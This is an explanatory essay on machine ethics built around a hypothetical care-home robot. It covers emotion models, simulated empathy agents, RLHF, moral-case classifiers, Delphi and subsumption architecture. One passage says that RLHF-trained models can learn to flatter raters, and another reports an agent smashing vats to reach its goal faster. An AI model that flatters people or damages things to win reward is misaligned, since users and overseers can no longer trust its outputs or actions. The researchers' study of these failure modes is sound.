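Suppose the robot is about to pass a resident, with a hope of 0.4 that she will thank it and a fear of 0.6 that she will flinch. The valence is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If she does neither, the hope turns into 0.4 of frustration and the fear into 0.6 of relief, and the valence becomes +0.2. A second equation gives the same result:

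V(after the event) = V(actual outcome) − V(expected outcome)

Here the valence is 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2. This is another prediction error, and Balkenius and colleagues relate it to the errors that drive reinforcement learning. They suggest feeding the valence into a method such as Q-learning, so that it changes what the robot does.

The second equation works better as a learning signal than as a theory of emotion. If the robot fully expects to frighten someone and does, the valence afterwards is 0. That is reasonable for learning, since the robot has learned nothing new, but the fright is just as bad for the resident. The equation also makes unexpected praise pleasant, whereas too much praise can turn into embarrassment, according to the article.

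In this scheme, shame and pride are social versions of fear and hope. Shame is the expectation of scorn or other social punishment, and pride is the expectation of praise. A robot could therefore hold back from overtaking because it expects a scolding, even if nobody has scolded it yet.

The proposal's main addition to the methods described so far is learning by observation. If the robot sees a porter push a trolley past a resident who then cries out, it can lower the value it assigns to overtaking, exactly as if it had overtaken her itself. The robot can learn this without going near anyone, so it has less need to learn by startling residents. To do this, it must recognise that the porter's movement is the same act as one of its own. The brain may do this with mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same.

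The robot might also learn about the people involved. After seeing the porter do this twice, it could expect him to do it again and be ready to intervene. It is less clear what the robot should conclude about the resident. Balkenius and colleagues say that it might value her less, as someone whom others push around, or more, to make up for the harm, and that each happens in some situations.

A learner can also pick up bad behaviour by watching others. In a well-known experiment by Albert Bandura, children of about three and a half to six who saw an adult attack a doll were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who hadn't. Because a doll doesn't cry, the children saw the violence without the distress that might have put them off it.

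The full design has seven competences:

| Competence | What the care-home robot could do with it |
|---|---|
| Values grounded in its own body | Treat a blow to its casing or a low battery as bad |
| Development | Pick up the home's customs through long contact with residents and staff |
| Social emotions | Hold back because it expects a scolding |
| Learning by observation | Learn from the porter's mistake |
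| Perceiving causes | Tell whether the porter or a wet floor made someone fall |
| Learning what acts lead to | Work backwards from a result it wants to an act that brings it about |
| Understanding others' goals | See that a resident is heading for the garden door, and move aside |

Psychology experiments give some reason to think a robot could perceive causes and goals from movement alone. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly everyone saw characters with intentions, such as a bully chasing a victim. In a later experiment with simple moving objects, a model based on physical factors such as force and distance predicted 80% of people's choices about which of two harmful acts was more severe. Infants of six and ten months preferred a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down.

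All this evidence is about people. The article by Balkenius and colleagues outlines a design but reports no robot with the seven competences and no test of how they would work together. They write that each competence can be implemented in different ways, so most of the engineering remains to be done.

### Agents that respond to another's pain

Several teams have built smaller parts of such a system, nearly always in simulation. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) starts with an agent's own pain. The agent moves around a grid and predicts where each move will take it. When it hits a dangerous object, its controls reverse, so a command to go right moves it left. The program counts the resulting prediction error as pain.

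The agent turns red when it is in pain, and it can see its own colour, which stands in for a facial expression. Its controller is a spiking neural network, in which units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. The units that detect red fire 200 milliseconds after the units that produce it. The network learns by association, strengthening connections between units that fire close together in time, so after 100 rounds of training the sight of red alone can activate the agent's pain units.

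The researchers then put the trained agent in a safe area and a second agent in a danger zone that it couldn't leave. When the second agent got hurt and turned red, the first one's pain units fired. It used reinforcement learning to find a switch that freed the second agent, which ended the pain of both. The first agent didn't turn red, because some of its units respond only to its own pain. Those units also let it tell its own pain from the other agent's. But the researchers didn't compare it with an agent that lacked the pain network, and it had no task of its own to give up.

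In a later paper by members of the same group, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the agent earns 10 for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for each step, so a detour to help reduces its total reward. The researchers also varied its "empathy level", the rate at which its pain units fire. Out of every ten episodes, the agent helped in all ten at a level of 95%, five to nine at 70%, three to six at 45%, and none at 10%.

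These results depend on numbers that the designers chose. They adopted the principle "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress" and gave the empathic reward a large weight, so that helping would take priority. By their figures, the agent began to help when the empathic reward was 47.3% of the total, or about 9 points compared with 10 for its own task.

In another test, three agents could clear ten snowdrifts. Each drift cleared gave every agent 6 points and took 4 from the agent that cleared it. The empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average. Agents using standard deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, cleared 4.28, and agents trained directly on shared rewards cleared 6.71. The game is a weak test of self-sacrifice because an agent still gains 2 points for each drift it clears. With their empathy level set to zero, the same empathic agents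 cleared 0.3 drifts, fewer than sensible selfish agents should.

The group also put the system on two small Nao robots. A person bent one robot's arm, and the other robot called out "Stop it!" The researchers sent the first robot's joint signals directly to the second robot, so it didn't recognise the injury by sight.

#### Distress that isn't real

An agent that responds to distress can be manipulated. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a partner that, when safe, had a 50% chance of faking distress. Over ten trials, the empathic agent helped 124 times when the distress was real and 63 times when it was faked, and it reached its own goal in only four trials. The researchers then had the agent check the partner's surroundings for danger as well as its colour. The agent was no longer deceived, and it reached its goal in all ten trials. They acknowledge that the deception was easy to detect.

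Another defence is to learn whom to help. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents share part of their reward with others, depending on the relationship they have learned to have with each one. This is meant to make the agents harder to exploit. It may suit trading partners, but a care-home robot shouldn't give less help to residents who do nothing for it in return.

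#### Imagining a change of places

An agent could also judge another's situation by evaluating it as if it were its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took this idea from the golden rule. Their program swaps the two agents' positions in its description of the scene and uses its own learned values to estimate the value of the other's position. It then takes a weighted average of this estimate and the value of its own position. A "selfishness" setting of 1 ignores the other agent, and 0.5 counts both equally.

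In the first task, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500, and nothing for sparing the cat. A selfish robot had a reason to injure the cat, since it was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time during training. A standard learner with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also caused less harm, but the empathic method has the advantage of not needing that harm to be listed in advance.

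In the second task, a robot and a person collected batteries, each worth less to its owner than the one before. They divided the batteries most equally when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer than the person.

The method fails where the two agents differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into the wall, which would hurt a cat. In the care home, a different mistake is more likely. A robot with a metal casing may learn that a bump at walking pace is harmless, and it would be more dangerous if it projected that experience onto a woman with brittle bones. The program also used hand-written code to swap the agents, which worked even when the cat was out of sight.

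Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used a similar exchange of positions in a task based on a Chinese story, in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can get stuck in a vat itself, so it can learn that being in one is bad and apply this to a trapped person. The researchers added two terms to its reward, a penalty for irreversible damage and an empathy term, and tried them separately and together:

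| Reward used in training | Rescue rate, person on the short route | Rescue rate, person off the route | Vats left intact, nobody trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 98.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Task and damage penalty | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Task and empathy | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The agent with only the task reward rescued almost everyone on the short route, but it smashed the vats to reach its goal faster. An observer who saw only that layout might have thought it cared about the person. The agent with the damage penalty left people in the vat to avoid breaking anything. Only the full reward produced the behaviour the researchers wanted, and they had to specify both added terms themselves.

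#### Sharing another's needs

Coupling makes one agent's needs part of another agent's own. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) based their first task on monkeys that share food through a mesh. Each of two agents has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at every step. One agent has the food and can either eat it or pass it to the other. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

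The agent's reward is the reduction in its "drive", a measure of how far it is from a healthy state. In the coupled version, the drive is:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

An agent's drive is about 2.94 higher when its energy is low than when it is high. An agent with low energy therefore gains about 2.94 by eating, and it gains about 1.47 by feeding a partner whose energy is low. Without the coupling, it gains nothing by feeding the partner.

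Yoshida and Man ran four versions 20 times each. Agents that weren't coupled to their partner rarely shared food, and seeing the partner's energy made little difference. Coupled agents shared often and kept both agents alive for long periods. Those that could see the partner's energy gave more when the partner was in need, while those that couldn't gave food indiscriminately.

This resembles the distinction between affective and cognitive empathy in research on psychopathy. A fairly small coupling was enough to produce help, and seeing the need then made the help more precise. This is more useful than the finding that seeing the need alone didn't produce help, which reveals little about empathy because an agent that maximises its own reward has no reason to act on information that doesn't affect that reward.

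A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), required the agent to infer its partner's need from an outward expression. The agent learned how its own energy affected its expression, then used this to read its partner's. On a small track where the agent had to carry the food, pairs survived for about 350 steps when it only observed, 2,147 when it was only coupled, and between 2,625 and 2,812 when it both observed and was coupled. Without training in reading expressions, pairs in this last condition survived only 1,125 to 1,182 steps.

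This worked because both agents expressed the same needs in the same way. Residents express the same need in different ways, and a robot has no face of its own from which to learn what their expressions mean. For example, a resident with dementia who calls out most of the day may be in no more pain than a quiet neighbour.

More recent studies have continued to use artificial agents. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a small network learned a "help" unit that received signals from units that responded both to its own distress and to its partner's. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) also reports a simulation, with no human participants.

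### Approval as a reward

People disapprove of many acts that cause no visible distress. A robot might, for example, block the chapel door during a service or announce the name of someone's medicine in front of visitors. If it treated a frown or a sharp word as a small punishment, it could learn to avoid such acts. It could also learn customs that differ from one home to the next and would be hard to write down in advance.

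Such a robot might have trouble with the distinction that interested Blair. Disapproval follows both cruelty and bad manners, and a single number represents only its strength. If staff scold the robot more sharply for muddy wheels than for hurrying a nervous resident, it will learn to take more care to keep its wheels clean than to avoid hurrying residents.

The robot would also learn most from the people who complain. If two residents both hate being overtaken but only one scolds the robot, it will learn to wait for that resident and keep pushing past the other. Where staff are used to ignoring someone's calls, nobody will disapprove when the robot ignores those calls too.

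Developers of language models collect approval more systematically, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

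P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50%. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the chance rises to 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, to 88%. The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. People need to rate only a sample of answers, because the reward model can score any number of new ones.

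OpenAI used this method with about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT in 2022, after first training it on answers that people had written. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Approval can therefore change a model's conduct a great deal. However, the contractors followed OpenAI's written instructions about what makes an answer good, so the company's values shaped their ratings.

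Unlike a cry of distress, a rating usually comes from someone the act doesn't affect. Someone who reads advice about a painful illness can judge whether it sounds kind and sensible, but doesn't have to live with the result. This distance lets raters consider long-term effects and people who aren't present. It also means that the model learns to produce what looks good to a rater, which can include flattery.

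### When a cry should not stop the treatment

In all the rescue experiments above, helping someone and ending their distress are the same thing, but in care work they often differ. Suppose a nurse is changing the dressing on a resident's leg ulcer while the robot holds a tray of clean dressings. The old dressing sticks and the resident cries out. Stopping would ease her distress, but she needs the treatment and agreed to it that morning.

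When a patient shows distress, a robot with Blair's mechanism would back away, taking the clean dressings with it. It would also learn to associate holding the tray with distress, and after a few treatments it would avoid the job.

The observer that Balkenius and colleagues describe might do worse. It would lower the value it assigns to changing dressings, mark the nurse as someone who hurts people, and perhaps get in her way. Understanding goals might help it see that the nurse is trying to heal the leg. But their example of how to infer a goal is to check whether someone's movements fit approaching, avoiding or ignoring an object. The resident pulls her leg away, so by that test the robot would conclude that the dressing is bad for her and that it should help her avoid it.

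The check against faked distress wouldn't solve this either. It asks whether the resident is really suffering, and she is.

Coupled needs come closer to a solution, because the reward depends on changes in the resident's condition. Suppose her drive is 4 before the treatment, rises to 6 during it, and falls to 1 once the leg has healed. The rewards are −2 and then +5, a total of +3, so the treatment is worth the pain. This works only if the drive includes the state of her leg as well as her present pain, and if the leg heals soon. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a reward of 5 that comes 100 steps later counts for only 1.83, and the total becomes −0.17. The robot would learn to support the treatment only if the leg healed within about 91 steps, but an ulcer takes weeks to heal.

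Approval can come sooner than healing, since the nurse could praise the robot for staying and the resident might thank it once the pain had passed. With enough such praise, and a camera that could recognise a treatment, the robot would learn to keep still when someone cried out during one. But it might have learned only to respond to a proxy cue, such as the nurse's uniform. In that case, it would hold the tray just as steadily if a nurse handled the resident roughly or carried on after the resident had asked her to stop.

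## Learning to judge moral cases from examples

A robot that has learned to keep still near a nurse's uniform can't distinguish proper treatment from rough handling. Its engineers could try to teach it the difference with written cases, each labelled with a verdict from the staff. For example, the staff might label a case "acceptable" (+1) if a resident cries out during a treatment she has agreed to, and "unacceptable" (−1) if she cries out and has asked the nurse to stop.

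A simple neural network can learn from these cases with almost the same arithmetic as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The features of a case are the cues, their links add up to a prediction, and the staff's verdict is the outcome. If all the links start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.3, the first case raises the links for "cries out" and "has agreed" to 0.30 each. The network then predicts +0.30 for the second case, so the error is −1.30. "Cries out" falls to −0.09 and "has asked her to stop" falls to −0.39. If the engineers keep alternating the two cases, "has agreed" ends up at +1, "has asked her to stop" at −1, and "cries out" at 0, so the cry no longer affects the prediction.

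Learning from examples gives the network the right answer for each case, whereas reward-based learning gives the robot only a score for what it did and leaves it to find out what would have been better. Examples can also be provided without frightening anyone. But the network learns only to judge actions, not to control the robot, and its judgements are only as good as the descriptions it receives. If the microphone misses the resident's "stop", the network will judge that carrying on is acceptable.

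### Reasons that change sides

The engineers also assumed that each feature always counts in the same direction, which moral particularists deny. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, one of the most radical particularists, argues that a feature may count for an act in one case and against it in another, and that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that even when a principle gives the right answer, particularists think the features of the case, not the principle, make the act right or wrong.

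Jun Kyung You, in *Moral Artifacts*, retells one of Dancy's examples. A man hits a woman with his car, then visits her in hospital and pays for special care. We approve until we learn that he is trying to seduce her away from her partner. One could add "unless he means to seduce her" to the principle that he should make amends, but he might also be trying to stop her from suing him, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. *Moral Artifacts* goes further than Dancy's text and suggests that the payments then count against the man, so that the more he spends on her care, the worse he looks.

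A network that only adds up links can't represent this change. If each unit of spending adds 0.5, more spending always improves the verdict, whatever the motive. The engineers could add a hidden unit between the input and the output, which might learn to respond to spending only when seduction is also present. If each unit of spending then subtracts 1 through the hidden unit, the net effect of each unit is −0.5 and the payments count against him. Networks with hidden units can therefore learn the kind of reversal that interests particularists, but they won't necessarily learn it from a given set of cases.

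Paul Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience, thinks people's moral knowledge works roughly this way. In *Rules*, he warns that a fixation on rules may misrepresent how skilled moral thinkers think. On his account, training divides up a space of possible patterns of brain activity. Typical cases of cruelty or fairness form clusters in this space, each around a prototype, and a person recognises a new case as cruel because its pattern falls close to the prototype for cruelty. The skill resembles recognising a face, which most people do well without being able to say how.

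Critics of particularism asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. People learn moral concepts from examples, and the examples seem to need something in common that a principle could state. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argued that this doesn't follow. He suggested that neural networks might show how a learner could generalise to new cases without using moral principles.

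### Jack and Jill

The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a network on short descriptions of killing and letting die. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that there were 22 training cases. For example, Jack killing Jill counts as permissible when innocent lives are saved, but not when he makes a lot of money. Guarini then gave the network another 38 cases, and Wallach calls it "relatively good" at sorting them.

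The training cases had to show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same permissible and impermissible things, or the network could become biased towards one sex. A network can easily learn to use a name as a proxy for permissibility, and with 22 cases, a few unmatched ones make up a large part of the training data.

Guarini also wanted to know whether a network could revise its verdicts, as people do when they argue. Contrast cases, which differ in a single feature but receive different verdicts, can prompt a revision. Someone who would allow Jill to kill Jack to save innocent people, but not allow Jack to kill Jill for the same purpose, must either explain why it matters who does the killing or change one of the verdicts. Guarini added a second network for reclassifying cases, and concluded that while nontrivial classification might be possible without principles, reclassification was "more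 problematic". Wallach reports that the system couldn't derive a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts, abilities Guarini thought a more developed moral agent would need.

This seems right for the contrast cases. The claim that the sex of the killer makes no difference is already a general one, and a network that only sorts cases cannot express it. Guarini thought particularists had some insights but underestimated certain kinds of principle.

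Guarini went on to examine what such networks learn. His later Moral Case Classifier has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and a single output, which should be 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. It receives a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence". After each phrase, another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' activity and feed it back, so the network can combine each phrase with the earlier ones. The vocabulary consists of two people, two acts, six motives and eight consequences. This allows only 252 cases with at most one motive and one consequence each, although some of Guarini's cases had several of each.

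The network could be trained to give a verdict only on the complete case, or to give one at each stage of the description as well. Guarini found the second method far better, and some networks couldn't be trained without it. This makes the results less helpful to a particularist than they first appear, because a trainer who supplies a verdict on "Jill kills Jack", then another once "in self-defence" is added, comes close to teaching the network what each phrase contributes.

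The most interesting test used 59 training cases and 267 test cases, and drew on a thought experiment by Judith Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself within nine months. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, and argued that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion may be permissible too. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills the fetus.

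Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, trained the network to agree with these people that allowing someone to die was permissible if it brought freedom from an imposed burden, but killing someone with the same result was not. The network classified as impermissible a case in which Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. But when Guarini examined the hidden units, their pattern for this case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. He measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely each cluster spreads. The burden, the months in bed and the invasion of privacy had all appeared in many permissible cases, and they still affected where the case lay even though the killing determined its classification.

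This gives some support to Churchland, because the network arranged the cases by similarity without any instruction about which were similar. It may also explain why Thomson's argument changes some people's minds. They may sense that the two cases are alike before they can say why.

It gives less support to Dancy. Guarini distinguishes total principles, which settle a case whatever else is true of it, from contributory ones, which state only that a feature counts for or against an act. "Killing is wrong" is false as a total principle if self-defence can justify killing, but it may be true as a contributory one. Dancy rejects both kinds. Guarini argues that contributory principles describe his trained network well, since killing still counts against an act even when other features outweigh it. In an earlier article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini used similar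 networks to question whether this sort of learning fits Dancy's particularism at all.

None of the principles is stated in the network. Guarini says it contains implicit reasons, which some higher process would have to make explicit before anyone could argue about them. He also calls the network a crude, toy-like approximation. It shows that a learner can judge a very small set of cases without stated principles, but someone has to choose the verdicts it learns from, and that person may well rely on principles.

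### Evolving a moral character

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean wanted a network to learn something closer to character. Their main influence is virtue ethics, which focuses on what kind of person to be rather than which acts to allow. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the agent starts with a set of dispositional traits and data on how people typically behave. It learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it should predict behaviour consistent with its training.

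The learning method is neuroevolution, a form of artificial evolution that evolves neural networks. In some versions, such as NEAT, the number of units and connections evolves along with the strength of the connections, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how complicated a moral disposition is. But if each network's score depends on agreement with the data, evolution favours networks that match what people typically do, whether or not that is good.

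Howard and Muntean programmed a small example based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which has too few places for everyone in the water. *Artificial Moral Cognition* discusses this example and an extension to NEAT only briefly, and offers the MATLAB code and data on request. Stenseke (2021) builds on their theory in *Artificial virtuous agents*, yet he says that none of the handful of articles on constructing such agents gives any implementation details. A survey of more than 50 machine ethics implementations found none that focused mainly on virtue.

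Stenseke does make one suggestion that would help the care home, which is that a companion robot for elderly people should have different virtues from a self-driving car because they do different jobs. The robot might need to wait patiently behind a slow walker in a corridor, but a car moving that slowly on a motorway could cause an accident. The engineers would then need examples from care work, since a general collection of human behaviour could teach the robot the wrong habits for its job.

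### Delphi

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, instead covers as much of everyday life as possible. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. About 1.5 million come from one dataset of everyday situations, and the rest come from collections of short moral stories, examples of social bias and clear-cut moral cases.

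The developers converted these into questions and answers and used them to train a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on other questions that require common sense. Delphi can answer with yes, no or a short phrase. For example, it labels helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested it on Norm Bank cases that it hadn't seen in training:

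| Model | Agreement with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements, and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The table only partly supports this. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points and put it above the newer GPT-4, so much of the difference may come from whether a model has been shown the kind of answer the test requires. Delphi reached 86.9% with 0.1% of its training data, about 1,700 cases, so it must have already contained a good deal of relevant knowledge from its earlier training. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and these scores are a poor guide to how they would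 do.

A higher score might not show that a model reasons well about moral cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They warn that existing tests mainly measure whether a model matches human verdicts on curated cases, and may not measure the reasoning it needs when people rely on it.

#### Whose judgements, and about what?

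An early reply to Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that many of its answers aren't moral judgements. Delphi's answers include that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and that Mormons should not drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture, following recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. Blair based his tests of psychopaths on that distinction.

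Delphi's short phrases still preserve some of the difference. It labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude", whereas a robot that learned from scolding would have only two amounts of disapproval. The care home could use this distinction, for instance by letting the robot be rude but not dangerous in an emergency.

The critics' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Delphi's accuracy on the test indicates its accuracy elsewhere only if the Norm Bank is a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and nobody knows how to tell whether it is. Jiang and colleagues argue that a large collection of ordinary people's views at least reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. But the researchers still chose the datasets, and most of the crowdworkers were white, educated Americans. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that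 Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later decided that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, because a prejudice may be widely shared. Jiang and colleagues agree, and see Delphi as supplying only the first half of the procedure, the search for patterns in people's judgements.

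### One word changed

Delphi classifies killing a bear to save a child as okay and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The two cases differ by only one word, and most people would agree with both verdicts. These verdicts alone don't show that Delphi has learned when a purpose is important enough to justify killing an animal.

A much simpler learner could give the same answers. Suppose it has one link for each act and one for each purpose, with these invented strengths:

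| Case | Act | Purpose | Sum | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | −1 | none | −1 | Wrong |
| Killing a bear to please a child | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | −1 | +2 | +1 | Okay |

This learner has no information about what a bear might do to a child. It would also classify killing a bear in a zoo to save a child from drowning somewhere else as acceptable, because the sum is the same.

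Delphi is probably not as simple as this, because it seems to have learned something about how a qualification changes a judgement. It scored 89.7% after training on a mixture of plain cases, such as "speaking", and qualified ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", but 87.1% after training on seven times as many plain cases. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi disapproves of ignoring a phone call from the boss, still disapproves if this happens during workdays, but accepts it if the person is in a meeting. A learner that treated every added phrase as an excuse would also have accepted ignoring the call during workdays.

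Some of Delphi's other answers look more like the simple learner's. It has trouble with acts that may be illegal, and its developers give the example of running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* mentions that Delphi calls becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". One could invent a reason for that difference, but it might equally come from the words that appear near "robot" and "cyborg" in the training text.

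A single pair can't distinguish these possibilities, because a right answer may come from the wrong feature. Changing one detail in small steps helps to show where the verdict changes. For example, one could ask Delphi about a birthday present and vary only the price. Somebody who thinks a present can be too stingy or too lavish should change their verdict once or twice as the price goes up. If Delphi's verdict switched back and forth many times, it would probably depend on the figures themselves and not on how generous the present was.

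## How behaviour-based robots choose what to do

Delphi can classify an act as rude or dangerous, but a robot using it would still need a way to turn that label into movement. Behaviour-based robotics starts with movement. The robot's movement depends on how its many small control processes, called behaviours, combine.

### Sense, model, plan, act

Until the mid-1980s, most roboticists built control systems that used sensor data to model the robot's surroundings, planned a series of actions from that model, and then drove the motors to carry them out. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called this the sense-model-plan-act framework. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, remembers a similar three-part scheme as the dominant view in AI when Brooks challenged it.

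The best-known robot of this kind was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. It worked in specially prepared rooms that contained only large painted blocks and wedges, with dark skirting boards that helped its camera find the edge of the floor. Brooks writes in *New Approaches to Robotics* that robots built on this framework often took one to five minutes, or longer, to complete one cycle. A care-home resident who walks at 0.3 metres per second covers 18 metres in a minute, so a robot this slow would steer to avoid a position she had already left.

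Shakey's experimenters sometimes changed its world by having a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. The Stanford Cart, another early robot, got lost when shadows moved with the sun.

Computers are now so much faster that the delay alone would be a poor reason to give up planning, but Brooks had other objections. Every link in the chain has to work before the robot can do anything, and a change to one link may force changes to its neighbours. He also argued that a complete model of the world is impossible to obtain and that a robot can act competently without one. Instead, he connected sensors to motors by many short routes.

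### Fear and love from two wires

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined how little machinery such a robot might need. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each back wheel, and each sensor controls one motor. The vehicle's apparent character depends on whether the wires cross and whether light makes the wheels speed up or slow down:

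| Wires | Effect of light | What the vehicle does | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Wheel speeds up | Turns away from a lamp and slows down in the dark | Afraid |
| Crossed | Wheel speeds up | Turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggressive |
| Straight | Wheel slows down | Turns towards the lamp and stops, facing it | Loving |
| Crossed | Wheel slows down | Lingers near the lamp, facing away | Exploring |

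If a lamp is ahead of the vehicle and to its left, the left sensor might read 0.8 and the right one 0.4. When each sensor is wired to speed up the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns twice as fast as the right, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle turns left, toward the lamp, and speeds toward it.

"Afraid" describes the first vehicle's behaviour around lamps fairly well and even helps to predict its next turn. However, fear is not the cause of that behaviour, and assuming that it is leads to bad predictions elsewhere. A frightened animal might also run from a dog in the dark, but this vehicle wouldn't. If an engineer gave the loving vehicle heat sensors, it might approach a resident and stop in front of her as if it were fond of her, but it would do the same with a radiator.

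Braitenberg proposed a law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". As Shalizi explains in a review of the book, it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature does it. This matters for functional morality because an observer judges it by what a system does. Many mechanisms could produce a few good encounters with residents, including one that would respond to radiators in the same way.

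### Layers that suppress one another

Behaviour-based robotics became well known through the subsumption architecture, which Brooks (1986) introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. The engineer builds a simple control system that works by itself, tests it thoroughly and never alters it again. She then adds a second layer on top, and later a third. A higher layer can inhibit a module in a lower layer by blocking its output for a set time, or suppress it by replacing its normal input with messages from the higher layer. The lower layer keeps running throughout.

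The care-home robot could have four layers:

| Layer | Sensor | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Stop on contact | Bumper | Halt the wheels |
| 1. Keep away from people | Range sensors | Move away from anything close |
| 2. Approach a cry | Microphones | Head for the sound |
| 3. Deliver | Wheel counters and a stored route | Head for the next room |

With only layers 0 and 1, the care-home robot would find an open space, stay there, and retreat when somebody approached. Brooks's first robot of this type, Allen, did this with its lowest layer. Two people could herd Allen through doors and between rows of disk drives, so two residents walking together might accidentally herd the care-home robot into the linen room. Allen didn't hit anything in several hours of operation, but Brooks admits that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly".

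If the engineer let layer 2 suppress layer 1 completely, the robot would drive straight at whoever had cried out, and only the bumper would stop it. Brooks avoided this problem with a module that takes the direction from a higher layer, adds a push away from nearby obstacles, and sends the adjusted direction to the wheels. With a module like this, the care-home robot can head for the cry and still go round a chair.

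The delivery layer also sends its directions through this module, so it competes with the cry layer. In Allen, the newer layer won, and the route planner's directions replaced the lower layer's random wandering. If the engineer copied this arrangement, a robot carrying tea would ignore every cry. To prevent this, she might add a wire that inhibits the delivery layer for ten seconds after each cry.

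Suppose the robot is on its way to room 12 when a woman cries out in the lounge behind it. The delivery layer keeps producing directions to room 12, but they no longer reach the wheels, and the robot turns towards the lounge. On the way it swerves around a man in the corridor. When he steps back into the robot, the bumper stops the wheels, whatever the other layers are sending. Ten seconds after the last cry, the robot turns round and takes the tea to room 12, whether or not anyone has helped the woman.

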